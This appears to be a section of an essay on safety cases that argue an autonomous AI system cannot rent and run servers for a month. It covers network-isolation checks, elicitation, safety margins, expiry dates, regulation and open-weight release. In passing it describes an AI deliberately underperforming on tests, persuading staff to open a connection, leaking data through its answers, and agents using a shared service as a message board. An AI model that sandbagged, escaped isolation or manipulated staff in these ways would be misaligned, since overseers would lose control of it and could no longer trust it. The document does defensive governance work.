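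This shortcut has to change when the argument is about a resource. The method that takes the least skill may need a lot of memory, and reducing the memory needed may take more skill or money. A developer who argues that a system lacks the memory for a task should therefore look for the method that uses the least memory. For example, the server-running system might pay one provider for the whole month in advance, which would remove much of the bookkeeping, so the estimate of 50 million tokens describes only one way to do the task.

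Barnett and Thiergart make a similar point about the assumption that a system that fails a proxy task cannot perform the dangerous task. This assumption would be false if there were an unexpected way to perform the dangerous task without the proxy task. They think evaluators who understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do might be able to justify the assumption for human misuse. They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting autonomously, because a system may find methods that people would not think of.

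The server system acts autonomously and could use a method that nobody has imagined, so a list of every method people can think of is weak evidence. It would be better to show that *any* method must use the resource it lacks. This can be shown for network access, but nobody has a comparable argument that running servers requires a million tokens in context at once.

It also matters who does the analysis. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to pick tasks on which the system does badly, and they suggest outside validation. Some attack methods are secret for national security reasons, so a developer may need a government agency's help to find the cheapest one.

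### What the system lacks

Lee and colleagues give an example of deductive reasoning in which a system cannot exfiltrate sensitive data if it has no external network access. They add that such reasoning requires stable premises. Even with stable premises, the conclusion does not quite follow, because the system could put the data in an answer and a person could pass it on.

Lee and colleagues call for inspection of the mechanism or adversarial testing to support claims about limited capabilities. A developer should do both, because a configuration file records only what somebody intended. An adequate check would try to open a connection from every machine that runs code for the model, and through every service those machines share, given Irregular's misconfigured tests and the shared service that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. Checking a sample is not enough, because if one of 100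 environments is open, an engineer who checks 30 at random will miss it 70% of the time.

The check should also separate what the software blocks from what a prompt forbids. A system that is told not to use its shell still has one, so the developer is relying on the system to follow the instruction, and showing that it will takes quite different evidence. For memory, the check has to cover every place where the system can write something that a later session could read.

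Some companies can't do this check alone. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications run on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. A firm that says its assistant has no memory needs both its own configuration file and a commitment from the model's provider.

Lee and colleagues also found that many safety cases don't say how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is. The developer can easily supply this information for a network check by recording the date, naming the person who ran the check, and keeping the script so that someone else can rerun it.

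### Whether anything can replace it

The only good evidence that nothing can replace a resource is a serious attempt to replace it that fails. The most developed guidance on such attempts concerns elicitation. At the most demanding standard in their template, Goemans and colleagues expect evaluators to give the model tools such as a web browser, build scaffolding around it and fine-tune it on relevant data. They revise all this over several rounds, until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they stop only when they know of no approach that would predictably improve performance by a large amount.

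The effort testers put into drawing out a model's capabilities should match the attacker. Goemans and colleagues accept less effort for unsophisticated attackers, but they want separate tests of the model as an agent, because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent that does more than the attacker could by talking to the model. Barnett and Thiergart think testers may need an advantage over users, such as permission to fine-tune and a version of the model without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. Autonomous systems have no human attacker to match, so testers would have to get close to the limit of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could show that testers had reached that point.

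Other people will keep improving tools after the tests end. Goemans and colleagues suggest following the public leaderboards for AI agents, developer communities and new research papers to see which enhancements work on similar models. They list two defeaters: some people have reasons to keep their improvements private, and a state may have better training data than the evaluators, such as a secret database of vulnerabilities. For both, they propose a conservative threshold, so that a real-world improvement in performance does not immediately make the system dangerous.

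A conservative threshold provides a margin of safety, which is the measured distance between what a system can do and what the hazardous task requires. To measure it, testers have to supply the missing resource, because a disconnected system will score zero at running servers however capable it is. Suppose the server system, given a connection, an account and a searchable store, runs its servers for three days before making a fatal mistake. The task takes 30 days, so the margin is tenfold. If the length of a successful run doubled every four months, the margin would last about 13 months. If someone also found a scaffold that immediately tripled the run length, the margin would last about seven months.

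A margin in context length can shrink quickly. If a step needed two million tokens in context, a 200,000-token window would be too short by a factor of ten. A single increase to a million tokens, like Claude Sonnet 4's, would reduce that to a factor of two.

The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a commentary on the cyber template, recommends less confidence as test results approach the threshold, because errors that seemed harmless further from it begin to matter. The tests may not represent the real task, the threshold may be too high, or the system may be underperforming on purpose. The institute expects developers of more capable systems to need arguments about safeguards as well.

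### How long it stays true

A claim that relies on a missing tool also needs control over changes to the system's tools. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit before any expansion of affordances. The previous steps suggest that auditors should repeat the attempts at substitution with the new tool in place, and also test it together with the system's existing tools, since Spera's theorem means that testing it alone would not be enough.

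Goemans and colleagues propose attaching two documents to a safety case. The revision protocol is the developer's plan for updating the case when circumstances change, and the emergency protocol is its plan for taking the system offline quickly if the case is failing. The proposal concerns new kinds of cyberattack, but both protocols suit an argument about affordances equally well. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm may come faster than anyone can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product.

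An expiry date helps with the second problem. A developer has commercial reasons to delay withdrawing a claim, but a claim with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it.

Weight security needs separate evidence, because a thief would not follow the developer's procedures for approving changes. The developer should say which attackers its security could stop, who has tested that, and how it would detect a theft. Without a way to detect theft, the developer could not know whether its claim still gave any protection.

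### How practice measures up

Lee and colleagues found that at most 10% of the 112 studies they reviewed link safety claims to operational monitoring and governance actions. They consider such links increasingly necessary as developers update models and change which tools the models can use, and want every safety case to name the events that require a new validation. The figure describes research papers, not companies. The search ended in August 2025, and several of the studies are older works on safety arguments outside AI. Still, a developer looking for a published example to copy would find few that cover what happens after deployment.

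*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria. One criterion is how a developer accounts for post-training enhancements, which include fine-tuning, scaffolding and tools. To score well, a framework must document how its capability measurements include such enhancements or state the size of a safety margin for those that arrive after testing, or do both. The developer should justify the margin with forecasts based on how fast earlier enhancements improved, and should allow for reasoning models, which often do better with more computation at the time of use.

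The table gives scores on that criterion and two related ones. The second is whether the developer commits to repeating evaluations on a schedule, and the third is whether it tracks risks outside the model, such as better scaffolding.

| Developer | Post-training enhancements | Evaluation schedule | Outside changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% | 10% |
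| Google DeepMind | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| Meta | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Half of the developers score zero on post-training enhancements, and the median is 5%. Microsoft scored 50% for committing to re-evaluate models at least every six months to measure progress in fine-tuning and tooling. Naver commits to an evaluation every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. These evaluations would show the effect of a better scaffold only if the testers used it, and Naver's framework doesn't require them to.

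OpenAI scored 90% for explaining how its tests match the efforts of likely attackers, but only 25% for enhancements. A developer can evidently describe thorough testing and still commit to little about the months after the test. Stelling and colleagues also note that the first version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a quantitative safety buffer, which the version they scored had dropped.

There is also little evidence on weight security. Amazon scored highest, at 50%, for proof that its security measures are good enough for the risk, and eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less.

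These scores measure what companies promise in one kind of document. Stelling and colleagues did not count system cards or research papers, and they scored whether a commitment exists, not its quality. A company's practices could be much better or much worse than its score suggests. In February 2026, Anthropic also replaced the policy they scored. Written commitments are still a large part of the evidence for a claim about the future, because outsiders cannot inspect what a company has not yet done.

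### What the law asks

Providers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. They have to consider a model's access to tools as a possible source of systemic risk, and test the model with scaffolding and tools like those it is expected to be used with. They should also update their report on the model when its affordances change materially, such as when it gains access to more tools. This is fairly close to the audit that Sharkey and colleagues recommend, although signatories still have to judge which changes are material.

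California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the developer. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer must also publish a new report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a model, but its own framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A developer could reasonably think that giving an unchanged model a shell or a memory isn't a substantial modification.

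Stelling and colleagues report that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promises an audit before every new tool takes on a legal risk that one with a vaguer framework avoids. This gives companies a reason to avoid the specific commitments that a sound rule-out argument needs.

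### The server claim rewritten

The first version of the claim was that the system could not run servers for a month because its records would be 250 times as long as its context window. A defensible version would rely on the missing connection instead of the context window. Every detail of the system and its tests in the table is invented.

| Part of the claim | What the developer would write |
|---|---|
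| Claim | From 1 November 2026 to 31 January 2027, this system cannot rent servers, run them unattended for a month and pay its own costs. |
| Kind of claim | Control. The model might be able to do the task elsewhere. |
| Scope | One version of the model with its scaffolding, on 40 named machines. The claim excludes human accomplices and copies of the model anywhere else. |
| Need | Every way of operating a rented server requires communication with it. |
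| Lack | On 28 October, engineers from outside the project tried and failed to open a connection from all 40 machines and every service they share. They repeat the test each week. |
| No way round | For two weeks, a red team wrote outputs in the model's place and tried to get a message out or persuade staff to open a connection. Every attempt failed. |
| Duration | Two people who never read the model's outputs must approve any change to the network. An outside firm has tested the security of the weights. |
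| Margin | With a connection, an account and a searchable store, the model kept simulated servers running for three days out of 30. |
| Expiry | 31 January 2027. Staff will end every running session by that date. |
| Void at once if | Anyone adds a tool, machine, shared service or user, changes the model or its scaffolding, or finds an open connection, or if the weights may have been stolen. |
| Main doubt | The system may find a route out that neither the engineers nor the red team considered. |

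The red team writes the outputs itself so that the result does not depend on how persuasive or inventive the current model is. A future model may still be more persuasive than people are, which is one reason the claim should lapse when the model changes. The two-approver rule addresses the worry that a capable system could persuade someone to give it a connection.

The margin is secondary, because the control argument does not depend on the model being bad at running servers. The result still shows how much would go wrong if the isolation failed. With a tenfold margin, an open connection found after a week would be a serious fault, but if the model had managed all 30 days, the same fault might mean that a copy was already running elsewhere.

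Because the claim leaves out the context window, the developer need not revise it just because a new estimate shows that the task takes less text. The claim is also much narrower than "the system cannot run servers". It explicitly covers 40 machines for three months, which is probably all the developer ever had evidence for.

### Models that anyone can download

One objection is that such conditions make the claim useless for open-weight models. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot check the machines that run the model, approve changes to it, or end users' sessions on the expiry date. On this view, the conditions favour companies that keep their models closed.

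The objection is correct that no developer can make the claim in the table about a model that strangers run on their own computers. But loosening the conditions would not help, because releasing the model removes the protection itself, along with the paperwork that described it.

The developer can still make an inability claim by giving the model a network connection, money, a searchable store and the best available scaffolding, fine-tuning it for the task, and showing that it fails by a wide margin even then. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight and a more future-proof treatment of risk, because nobody can effectively take the model offline once others have copied it. They add that monitoring may not catch its harms in time.

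An expiry date then marks only the point after which the developer no longer expects the margin to hold, because the model will remain available. With the invented figures above, the developer would be releasing a model it expected to be able to run servers within about seven to 13 months, as other people improved the software around it. That is useful to know before release, even though nobody can act on it afterwards.

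The developer might reply that by then other models will do the task anyway, so its own model will add little risk. Stelling and colleagues found clauses to this effect in the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic, and object that they tie safety standards to what competitors do instead of to the level of risk. The reply may be true in a particular case, but a developer who makes it concedes that its model will be able to do the task.

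A developer that wants both openness and better evidence could first offer the model through its own servers for some months. Customers would build scaffolds that the developer's testers had not thought of, and the developer could measure how quickly the margin shrank before deciding whether to publish the weights.
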